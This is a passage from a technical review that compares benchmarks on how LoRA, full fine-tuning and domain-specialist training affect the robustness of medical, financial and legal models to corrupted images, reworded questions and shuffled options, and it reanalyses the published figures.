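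The researchers also moved the edges of the boxes that tell MedSAM where to look, since a busy doctor may draw them carelessly. They trained some models with exact boxes and others with boxes whose edges were randomly off by up to 100 pixels, on images 1,024 pixels wide. Scores in these tests average over exact and badly drawn boxes. Training with random errors improved every method on both skin collections but made every method worse on breast images, so the models became more robust to careless boxes and less robust to a new kind of image. The size of this tradeoff depended heavily on the method. LoRA's gain on its own collection rose from 0.012 to 0.035, while its loss on breast images grew from 0.142 to 0.228. Full fine-tuning went from a loss of 0.006 to a gain of 0.034 on its own collection, and its loss on breast images grew only from 0.014 to 0.029.

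In *RobustMedSAM*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue that the decoder also governs robustness to corruption. They combined parts of two pretrained models and trained only the decoder, on 35 medical datasets with 12 kinds of corruption. The Dice score on degraded images rose from 0.613 for the original SAM to 0.719. The original SAM had no medical training, so the gain reflects both better knowledge of medical images and better resistance to corruption.

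### Locating objects and answering questions

Cui and colleagues also claim that fine-tuning improves performance on a task at the expense of robustness. They base this claim on tests of vision-language models in object location, question answering and captioning. In object location, the model has to draw a box around something named in the question. The researchers fine-tuned the medical models with LoRA before this task, but used the models without fine-tuning for question answering and captioning.

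Corruption reduced the accuracy of MedGemma, Google's medical model, from 65.4% to 22.3% on object location. The accuracy of the newer MedGemma-1.5 fell from 69.2% to 29.0%. On question answering, MedGemma's accuracy fell by only 3.1 points. These results differ in both task and training, so they cannot separate the effects of the two.

The scoring of object location makes it sensitive to small errors. A box counts as right if its IoU with the correct box is at least 0.5. If the model's box has the right size but lies too far to one side by a fraction s of its width, then

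IoU = (1 − s)/(1 + s)

When a detection needs an intersection over union (IoU) of at least 0.5 to count as correct, a predicted box shifted by 30% of its width still passes, with an IoU of 0.54, but one shifted by 35% fails, with 0.48. A corruption that moves many boxes slightly can therefore cause a large loss of accuracy.

In question answering, by contrast, a model can often answer without relying on the picture. Kahl, Erkan and colleagues (2024), in *SURE-VQA*, trained models on medical questions with the images removed, and the models did surprisingly well. A model that barely uses the picture loses little accuracy when the picture is corrupted. Avoiding fine-tuning does not guarantee stability either. The general model Gemini-2.5-flash, also without fine-tuning, had the highest clean accuracy on the questions, 67.0%, but lost 36.1 points.

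The right comparison for the tuned MedGemma is the untuned model on the same location task, but Cui and colleagues give untuned results only for the general models, which scored between 0% and 10% on clean pictures. If the untuned MedGemma scores about as low, fine-tuning more than doubled its accuracy even on corrupted pictures, and there was no tradeoff.

Kahl and colleagues kept the task constant. They fine-tuned LLaVA-Med, a medical vision-language model, and the general model it was built on, using three sets of medical questions. They compared full fine-tuning, LoRA, IA3 and prompt tuning, which trains extra input signals, and also tested the models without fine-tuning. To measure robustness, they used test data that differed from the training data in one respect, such as X-rays instead of CT and MRI scans, or women instead of men. LoRA was the most accurate method on data like the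 training data. No method was consistently the most robust, and robustness depended more on the kind of shift than on the method.

That study defines robustness as one minus the relative degradation, so the two measures have the same weakness. In a separate test with IA3, switching from scans to X-rays and changing the type of question each did more harm than medium levels of blur, noise and brightness. A model that passes a corruption benchmark may therefore still fail in a new hospital department.

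### The opposite result in classification

*MoPET* (Doerrich, Würtinger and colleagues, 2026) contains the second benchmark, which covers classification. The paper introduces a way to combine many small trained modules in one model, but first compares the modules separately. The researchers fine-tuned three general image models, CLIP, DINO and DINOv3, on twelve medical datasets called MedMNIST. They trained on clean pictures, then gave each test picture one random corruption from a list suited to its dataset, at a random strength. The list includes leaving the picture unchanged, so the test is somewhat milder than one that corrupts every picture.

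Each cell below gives average clean accuracy followed by perturbed accuracy, which is clean accuracy minus the published drop. This assumes the drops are averages over the same twelve datasets. AdaptFormer is a type of adapter.

| Pretrained model | LoRA | Full fine-tuning | AdaptFormer |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 88.0% / 81.9% | 82.8% / 75.0% | 82.8% / 68.0% |
| DINO | 88.1% / 82.0% | 84.8% / 77.7% | 82.1% / 62.1% |
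| DINOv3 | 89.0% / 84.0% | 86.5% / 82.0% | 79.8% / 49.9% |

LoRA is better than full fine-tuning on both measures with all three models. With DINOv3, full fine-tuning has the smaller drop, 4.5 points compared with 5.0 for LoRA, and Doerrich and colleagues call it the most robust combination. But full fine-tuning scores 2.5 points lower than LoRA before the drop and 2 points lower after it, so a clinic would have no reason to prefer it.

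AdaptFormer lost a median of 19.3 points, far more than any other method, probably because it was trained poorly and not because it is an adapter. In the paper's comparison on four of the datasets, AdaptFormer with DINOv3 averaged 82.2% on clean images, while linear probing averaged 90.2%. An adapter can leave the pretrained features unchanged, so a well-trained one should not score eight points lower than a new head alone. On DermaMNIST, a version of HAM10000, AdaptFormer scored 69.9%, while always answering "nevus" would score about 67%. Doerrich and colleagues trained AdaptFormer at the same learning rate as LoRA, 0.001, and placed it in the attention layers, although its designers had attached it to the feed-forward network.

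### Explaining the disagreement

*MedFM-Robust* and *MoPET* both rank methods by the drop in score, but their results also conflict when methods are compared by score on corrupted images. On those images, full fine-tuning wins throughout *MedFM-Robust* and LoRA wins throughout *MoPET*. In each benchmark, the winner on corrupted images also won on clean ones. The two studies therefore disagree mainly about which method learns medical tasks better, and much less about which one trades accuracy for robustness.

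The difference between segmentation and classification does not explain this well. Kutlusan and Li found that LoRA matched or slightly outperformed full fine-tuning at segmenting polyps, and roughly matched it on skin lesions at rank 32.

The pretrained model has a clearer influence. LoRA's lead over full fine-tuning on corrupted images was about 7 points with CLIP and 2 with DINOv3. LoRA's drop on skin lesions differed sevenfold between MedSAM and SAM-Med2D. But no pretrained model appears in both benchmarks, so this influence cannot explain the reversal by itself.

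Differences in learning rate best fit the conflicting results for LoRA and full fine-tuning. LoRA did better when Doerrich and colleagues trained it at a rate of 0.001 and fully fine-tuned DINOv3 at 0.0001, but worse when Cui and colleagues used 0.0001 for both methods. Neither group searched for the best rate for each method, so this explanation is plausible but untested. Doerrich and colleagues also took their CLIP and DINO results for full fine-tuning from an earlier study, so those comparisons are less controlled than the one with DINOv3.

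The amount of data may also contribute. In *MoPET*, full fine-tuning with DINOv3 did especially badly on small datasets. On 1,080 retinal images, it scored 55.3% and LoRA scored 66.8%. On the much larger set of bowel tissue images, full fine-tuning scored 96.1% and LoRA 95.1%. Training used no random cropping, flipping or other augmentation, which probably made overfitting worse. But LoRA also won on the largest dataset, which had about 165,000 training images, and full fine-tuning won on fewer than 1,000 skin images in *MedFM-Robust*, so dataset size alone does not determine which method does better.

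Average scores can also hide the errors that matter most in a clinic. An average Dice score falls by about the same amount whether every outline gets slightly worse or the model misses a few lesions completely. Kutlusan and Li counted the complete misses among 380 polyp images from an unfamiliar collection. LoRA missed 40 polyps at rank 8 and 10 at rank 32, and full fine-tuning missed 25. A conventional network trained from scratch missed none, although its average Dice score was lower than LoRA's at rank 32. Each figure comes from a single run.

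### Gains in both accuracies

*On the Robustness of Medical Vision-Language Models* (Imam, Marew and Yaqub, 2025) compares BioMedCLIP, a model that matches medical images with descriptions, with a fine-tuned version called RobustMedCLIP. The researchers fine-tuned the image encoder using LoRA at rank 16 on 10% of each training set, using only clean images. They call this few-shot learning, although for the largest datasets it amounts to more than 9,000 images.

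The experiments tested the model on MedMNIST images and on the higher-resolution MediMeta collection, before and after adding seven general corruptions at five levels of severity. Each table cell gives accuracy on the clean images, followed by accuracy on the corrupted ones.

| Test pictures | BioMedCLIP | After LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| MediMeta, blood cells | 8.6% / 8.3% | 80.1% / 42.7% |
| MediMeta, mammograms | 46.9% / 48.6% | 60.7% / 60.6% |
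| MediMeta, chest X-rays | 37.5% / 38.0% | 60.9% / 50.8% |
| MediMeta, retinal photographs | 20.9% / 21.0% | 79.4% / 71.6% |
| MediMeta, retinal OCT scans | 20.7% / 22.1% | 67.7% / 48.2% |
| MedMNIST, blood cells | 22.7% / 21.2% | 70.1% / 55.6% |
| MedMNIST, breast ultrasound | 73.1% / 71.7% | 74.4% / 65.7% |
| MedMNIST, chest X-rays | 52.6% / 41.2% | 87.0% / 68.0% |
| MedMNIST, retinal photographs | 18.0% / 21.5% | 12.8% / 14.1% |
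| MedMNIST, retinal OCT scans | 25.5% / 27.4% | 46.5% / 50.5% |

Fine-tuning raised accuracy on both clean and corrupted images in eight of the ten cases. Breast ultrasound showed a tradeoff, and both accuracies fell for the retinal photographs in MedMNIST. The drop in accuracy from clean to corrupted images would be a misleading measure of the eight successes. For blood cells in MediMeta, this drop grew from 0.3 to 37.3 points even though accuracy on corrupted images rose fivefold.

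Two of the eight gains, however, are little evidence that the model learned anything useful. On MediMeta's retinal photographs, BioMedCLIP scored exactly 20.94% under almost every corruption, which suggests that it gave every picture the same answer. With only two classes, always giving the other answer would score 79.06%. The tuned model beat that by two pictures out of 640 on clean images and did worse under corruption. On the mammograms, it beat a constant answer by one picture. The other six gains, on blood cells, chest X-rays and OCT scans, are large enough to show that the model learned something useful.

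BioMedCLIP was a very weak starting point for these tasks, so almost any successful training would have improved both scores. The results for different amounts of data show more about the effects of later training. On MediMeta's blood cells, increasing the training data from 1% to 7% of the full set raised clean accuracy from 46.4% to 73.3% and perturbed accuracy from 31.2% to 44.8%. Going from 7% to 10% raised clean accuracy by 6.8 points but lowered perturbed accuracy by 2.1 points. This resembles the late loss of robustness in the ViT-Base experiments, though the 2.1-point drop may be due to chance. Imam and colleagues did not try full fine-tuning, so their results cannot settle the dispute over LoRA.

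Some pathology models have been fine-tuned specifically to make them more robust. Laboratories stain tissue differently and use different scanners, so a model may learn to recognise the laboratory instead of the disease. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) reports that fine-tuning ten pretrained models raised their average score on a robustness index from 0.72 to 0.87. Performance on diagnostic and other tasks also improved, with no observed tradeoff. The reported 43% performance gain is in a score based on the models' rankings, so the gain in accuracy could be much smaller.

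*Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) also reports gains in both, using LoRA at rank 32. Training took only 500 steps and changed the equivalent of 3% to 4% of each model's weights. Robustness improved with LoRA as part of the method, which suggests that low-rank updates are not inherently fragile.

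## Comparisons of released specialist and general models

Many developers publish medical, legal or financial versions of general models. Researchers can download a specialist and a general model, give both the same questions in clean and altered form, and compare the scores. This takes no training, so one study can cover many models. But the researchers did not choose the training data, the learning rate or which weights to update, and often cannot find out what the developers chose. They therefore cannot attribute a difference between two models to any one of these choices.

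The most informative comparison is between a specialist and its base model, the general model its developers started from. If a medical version of Llama beats an unrelated model such as Mistral, the reason may be Llama's pretraining, and the medical training may even have done harm. A specialist and its base share pretraining, size and architecture, but the difference between them still reflects everything the developers did afterwards. For MediPhi, a medical version of Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini, that included merging models as well as training on clinical material.

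### Patient records in three formats

*How Robust Are Large Language Models for Clinical Numeracy?* (Nguyen, Shiri and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models handle patients' measurements. It presents the same vital signs from 200 hospital patients in three formats: structured records with field names, sentences with fixed wording, and text modelled on real clinical notes. Each question requires a model to look up a value, calculate with values, find when a measurement passed a threshold or reached its extreme, or count the records that meet a condition. The paper reports 1,624 questions, but its counts for the separate tasks add up to 1,424.

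The table averages the four tasks with equal weight. Each cell gives accuracy on structured records, then on note-style text.

| Medical model (base model) | Base model | Medical model |
|---|---|---|
| MedGemma (Gemma 3 4B) | 71.1% / 59.1% | 46.6% / 44.2% |
| MediPhi (Phi-3.5-mini) | 70.7% / 61.0% | 40.5% / 34.5% |
| Meditron3 (Qwen2.5-7B) | 79.2% / 68.5% | 67.1% / 60.5% |
| Meditron3 (Llama 3.1 8B) | 47.5% / 50.4% | 34.2% / 33.8% |
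| UltraMedical (Llama 3.1 8B) | 47.5% / 50.4% | 53.7% / 35.8% |
| Huatuo-o1 (Llama 3.1 8B) | 47.5% / 50.4% | 60.5% / 47.2% |

In the first three rows, the medical model loses fewer points than its base when the format changes. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that medical models tend to have a smaller robustness gap. But these three models are also 8 to 30 points less accurate than their bases in both formats.

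UltraMedical and Huatuo-o1, both trained on written-out reasoning, do better than Llama 3.1 on structured records and worse on notes. This is a tradeoff, but it depends partly on which format counts as clean, because Llama 3.1 is unusually weak on structured records. On the fixed sentences, Llama 3.1 averages 57.3%, UltraMedical 56.8% and Huatuo-o1 60.0%. If the fixed sentences count as the clean format, UltraMedical is slightly worse than Llama 3.1 on both that format and notes, while Huatuo-o1 still shows a tradeoff.

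The individual tasks show how a low clean score can make a model look stable.

| Task and model | Structured records | Note-style text | Accuracy drop | Relative degradation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing values, Gemma 3 | 63.45% | 40.47% | 22.98 points | 36% |
| Comparing values, MedGemma | 1.56% | 1.83% | −0.27 points | −17% |
| Arithmetic, Phi-3.5-mini | 75.83% | 69.83% | 6.00 points | 8% |
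| Arithmetic, MediPhi | 22.00% | 16.50% | 5.50 points | 25% |

MedGemma answered 6 of 383 comparison questions correctly from structured records and 7 from notes. Its accuracy was too low to fall much, so the tiny difference can't be used to judge its robustness. The same model looked up values with 97.5% accuracy, so it could evidently read the records. Comparison answers must match a date and time exactly, and trouble with that format may have contributed to the failure. On arithmetic, MediPhi has a slightly smaller absolute drop in accuracy than its base model but three times the relative drop, so which of the two looks more robust depends on the measure.

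Abbreviations and missing units seem to cause much of the harm. When the researchers made only these two changes to the fixed sentences, Gemma's accuracy at counting records fell from 43.8% to 30.8%, about as low as on the note-style text. Changing the order of the measurements or the punctuation between them mattered much less.

### Reworded medical questions

Alkaeed, Qayyum and colleagues (2026), in *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?*, compared seven pairs of language models, each with one general and one medical model. They had a language model reword 200 multiple-choice questions from the DiagnosisQA and MedQA datasets in ten ways each, for example by expanding abbreviations or replacing clinical terms with everyday ones. Software and a clinician then removed rewordings that changed the meaning, which left 1,761. The table gives the share of rewordings that changed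 the medical model's answer minus the same share for the general model, so a positive number means the medical model was less stable.

| General model | DiagnosisQA | MedQA |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | +0.9 points | +2.6 points |
| Qwen2.5-3B | −0.1 | +0.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −1.3 | +5.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | −1.0 | +3.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | +2.2 | +2.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +2.7 | +3.8 |
| Mistral-7B | −2.2 | −0.4 |

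Only the 5.2-point difference is statistically significant (p = 0.02). If medical training had no effect on any pair and the 14 tests were independent, at least one test would still reach p < 0.05 about half the time. The study also had little power to detect small effects. Its reported effect sizes imply that a difference between the larger models had to reach roughly 4 to 7 points to be significant. The results therefore rule out a large, consistent effect of specialisation on these questions, but not a modest one.

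Some pairs are also less informative than others. The medical version of Qwen2.5-3B has the same accuracy and average confidence as the general version on both datasets, to two decimal places, so the medical training may have changed very little. In the Llama 3.1 row, the specialist model is MedLLaMA3, whose name suggests its developers started from the older Llama 3.

The main results come from models whose weights the researchers rounded to 4 bits to save memory. At full precision, the MedQA gap between MedLLaMA3 and Llama 3.1 shrank from about four points to one, while the gap for Qwen2.5-7B stayed about the same.

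A model can change its answers more often than another when questions are reworded and still be more accurate. The medical version of Qwen3-8B scored 72% on the original MedQA questions, compared with 56% for the general version. It changed about 16% of its answers when the questions were reworded. Even if every change had been from right to wrong, it would still have scored about 56% on the reworded questions. Alkaeed and colleagues do not report accuracy on the reworded questions, so their tables don't show which pairs involve a tradeoff.

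In *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare*, Alkaeed (June 2026) compared Llama 3 with a medical version, BioLlama3, on 100 questions. After changes to sentence structure, one measure of similarity to the reference answer fell by 4.3 points for Llama 3 and 5.4 for BioLlama3, and another fell by 2.8 and 8.0 points respectively. Alkaeed calls BioLlama3 the most robust of the five models tested, but these changes lowered its scores more than Llama 3's on both measures. Similarity is also a poor measure of correctness, because a single "not" can reverse a diagnosis while barely changing the score.

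### Equivalent questions about medical images

*Is There Knowledge Left to Extract?* (McLaughlin, Shubin and colleagues, 2026) compared two general vision-language models, Gemma and LLaVA, with their medical versions, MedGemma and LLaVA-Med. It used four tasks, each with 50 images with a disease and 50 without. The table gives the share of correct answers on chest X-rays for six ways of asking about pneumonia, when the models were told to answer in one word.

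| Question | Gemma | MedGemma | LLaVA | LLaVA-Med |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (A) Pneumonia or (B) no pneumonia? | 56% | 56% | 50% | 50% |
| (A) No pneumonia or (B) pneumonia? | 52% | 75% | 60% | 50% |
| Is the image normal? | 56% | 70% | 55% | 50% |
| Is the image abnormal? | 51% | 68% | 50% | 50% |
| Is there pneumonia? (with signs to consider) | 41% | 76% | 55% | 50% |
| Is there pneumonia? | 15% | 72% | 64% | 50% |

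Reversing the two options raised MedGemma's score by 19 points, and its scores varied by 20 points across the six questions. McLaughlin and colleagues rightly call this fragile. But Gemma's scores varied by 41 points, and MedGemma scored at least as high as Gemma on every question. Most of Gemma's variation comes from refusals. On the last question, it refused to answer for 84 of the 100 images and answered correctly for 15 of the other 16.

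LLaVA-Med appears perfectly stable because its answers did not depend on the images. Its other scores imply that it answered "no pneumonia" for every image on the first two questions and reported a problem in every image on the remaining four. Half the images show pneumonia, so either constant answer gives 50% accuracy.

Removing the instruction to answer in one word lowered MedGemma's average share of correct answers across all four tasks from 68% to 36%, mostly because it refused more often, while Gemma's stayed at 45%. If the one-word format counts as clean, MedGemma is 23 points better than its base on clean prompts and 9 points worse on altered ones, which is a clear tradeoff. The X-ray questions showed no tradeoff when the instruction was in place.

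### Shuffled answer options

*When Chain-of-Thought Backfires* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026) tests MedGemma-4B on 4,183 multiple-choice questions from Indian medical entrance exams, rearranging the four options in four ways. It reports that the model changed 59.1% of its answers on average.

| Change to the options | Accuracy | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.6% | – |
| Random shuffle | 27.3% | 57.8% |
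| Shift by one place | 20.2% | 72.9% |
| Shift by two places | 21.9% | 69.7% |
| Swap of wrong options only | 47.6% | 36.1% |

Two of these accuracies are below the 25% expected from guessing, which is odd for a model that can answer many of the questions correctly. A scoring error would explain this. The program may have compared letters without tracking which option each letter now stood for. In that case, if the right option moved from B to C and the model still chose it, the program would mark the answer as wrong and as changed. Swapping two wrong options would not affect accuracy, and the program would record a change only when the model had picked one of those two. That should happen for about two thirds of the 52.4% of questions the model got wrong, or 35% of all questions, which is close to the reported 36.1%.

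A model that had memorised the answer letters would produce similar figures even with correct scoring, but a scoring error fits better with the results of a voting test by Sadanandan and Behzadan. In this test of 1,000 questions, they did convert the letters back to the original options. MedGemma averaged 45.1% over four orderings, with 70% agreement between them, which suggests that the true rate of changed answers is nearer 30% than 59%.

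Asking MedGemma to reason step by step also lowered its accuracy, by 5.7 points, and adding three worked examples to the prompt lowered it by 11.9. The study did not test the base Gemma, so it cannot show whether medical training made the model more or less sensitive to prompt changes.

### Why the studies disagree

Joshi (2026) reached a more reassuring conclusion in *Performance of Large Language Models Under Input Variability in Health Care Applications* (*JMIR AI*). The study added typing errors to the inputs, replaced words with others that sound alike, or removed words. In 151 of 270 cases (56%), performance improved or fell by less than 5% of its original value. However, the 270 cases count each experimental condition three or four times, once for each measure of performance. Counting each of the 72 conditions once leaves that share at 56% but halves the share that improved, from 14%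 to 7%.

The type of alteration made a large difference:

| Alteration | Improved or stable | Clearly worse | Lost more than half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typing errors | 15 of 24 | 9 | 0 |
| Sound-alike words | 17 of 24 | 7 | 0 |
| Removed words | 8 of 24 | 12 | 4 |

The three models were GPT, Llama and BlueBERT, a smaller model for biomedical text. Of the 15 worst results among the 270 cases, 12 came from GPT and none from BlueBERT. This is weak evidence that specialisation helps, because the models are unrelated. Joshi also set aside thousands of training examples for BlueBERT, while the prompts for GPT and Llama each contained only five.

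*Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Domain-Specific Prompt Perturbations in Public Health Applications* (Zhao and Yang, 2026) found a similar contrast in four general models. Replacing medical terms with everyday words lowered accuracy by an average of 1.4 points. Adding a false health claim lowered it by 7.2 points, even though the prompt labelled the claim as unsupported.

Much of the disagreement over whether models are robust or fragile comes from differences in what researchers changed in their tests. Typing errors and everyday synonyms usually leave enough information to find the answer. Removing words can take that information away, and adding a false claim can steer the model towards a different answer. Changing the answer format can also cause refusals or expose a bias towards one letter.

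The measure also matters. Let a be the share of answers that change from right to wrong, b the share that change from wrong to right, and c the share that change from one wrong answer to another. Then

accuracy drop = a − b

answers changed = a + b + c

A model can change many answers while its accuracy changes little. Under false claims, Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4.1-nano each changed about 19.5% of their answers, but lost 6 and 8 points of accuracy, respectively. In the extreme case, LLaVA-Med changed all 100 answers between the first and last pneumonia questions, half from right to wrong and half from wrong to right, so its accuracy did not change. It would therefore appear perfectly robust in a comparison of accuracies, despite being completely unstable by the number of changed answers.

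### Law, finance and systems in use

Some comparisons in finance test specialist models against their base models, but on unaltered inputs. *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (2026) tests whether models can find errors in financial documents. It uses the F1 score, which combines the share of real errors found with the share of reported errors that are real. The financial model Fin-R1 scored 3.19%, down from 9.85% before fine-tuning, while Dianjin-R1-7B improved on its base and reached 15.81%. Specialisation can help or hurt performance on unaltered inputs in finance too, and with scores this low, a test on altered documents would reveal little.

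*Expect the Unexpected* (2025) alters the inputs but compares unrelated models. Its robustness score uses each model's worst result on each question across several alterations, including misspelled, incomplete and badly scanned text.

| Model | Clean score | Worst-case score |
|---|---|---|
| Palmyra-Fin (financial) | 0.96 | 0.83 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.95 | 0.83 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.94 | 0.80 |

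The financial model is about as robust as the two general ones. Its own base model might have done better or worse.

*RealFin* (2026) describes a total collapse of FinGPT, a version of Qwen-7B with a LoRA adapter, when the test hid information in the questions. It suggests more generally that the adapter interferes with the base model's reasoning. Attributing the collapse to the adapter would require Qwen-7B's score on the same questions without the adapter.

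General models in finance, like those in medicine, are affected more by some types of alteration than others. In *FinForesight* (2026), rewording changed 17% to 24% of predictions but hardly affected average scores. In *V-FiLLM* (2026), missing numbers, scanning errors and other noise in company reports lowered two general models' scores by 27 and 30 points on average.

In law, *Sycophants in the Courtroom* (2026) finds that misleading citations sway reasoning models more than ordinary instruction-tuned ones. *Which Changes Matter?* (2026) tests changes that should not affect which statute applies. It reports that a system that checks its answers against formal legal rules is less affected by them than prompting alone. Neither result isolates the effect of fine-tuning on legal text.

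These studies used benchmark questions, with most of the alterations made by programs or other language models, and none measured a specialist model's robustness in daily use at a hospital, law firm or bank. A working system may also correct spelling, retrieve documents or pass doubtful cases to a person, any of which could change the result. Joshi cites earlier research in which about 14% of health searches contained typing errors. To estimate how much such errors matter in practice, a hospital would need to record real questions, run the specialist and its base model on them, and have clinicians judge the answers.
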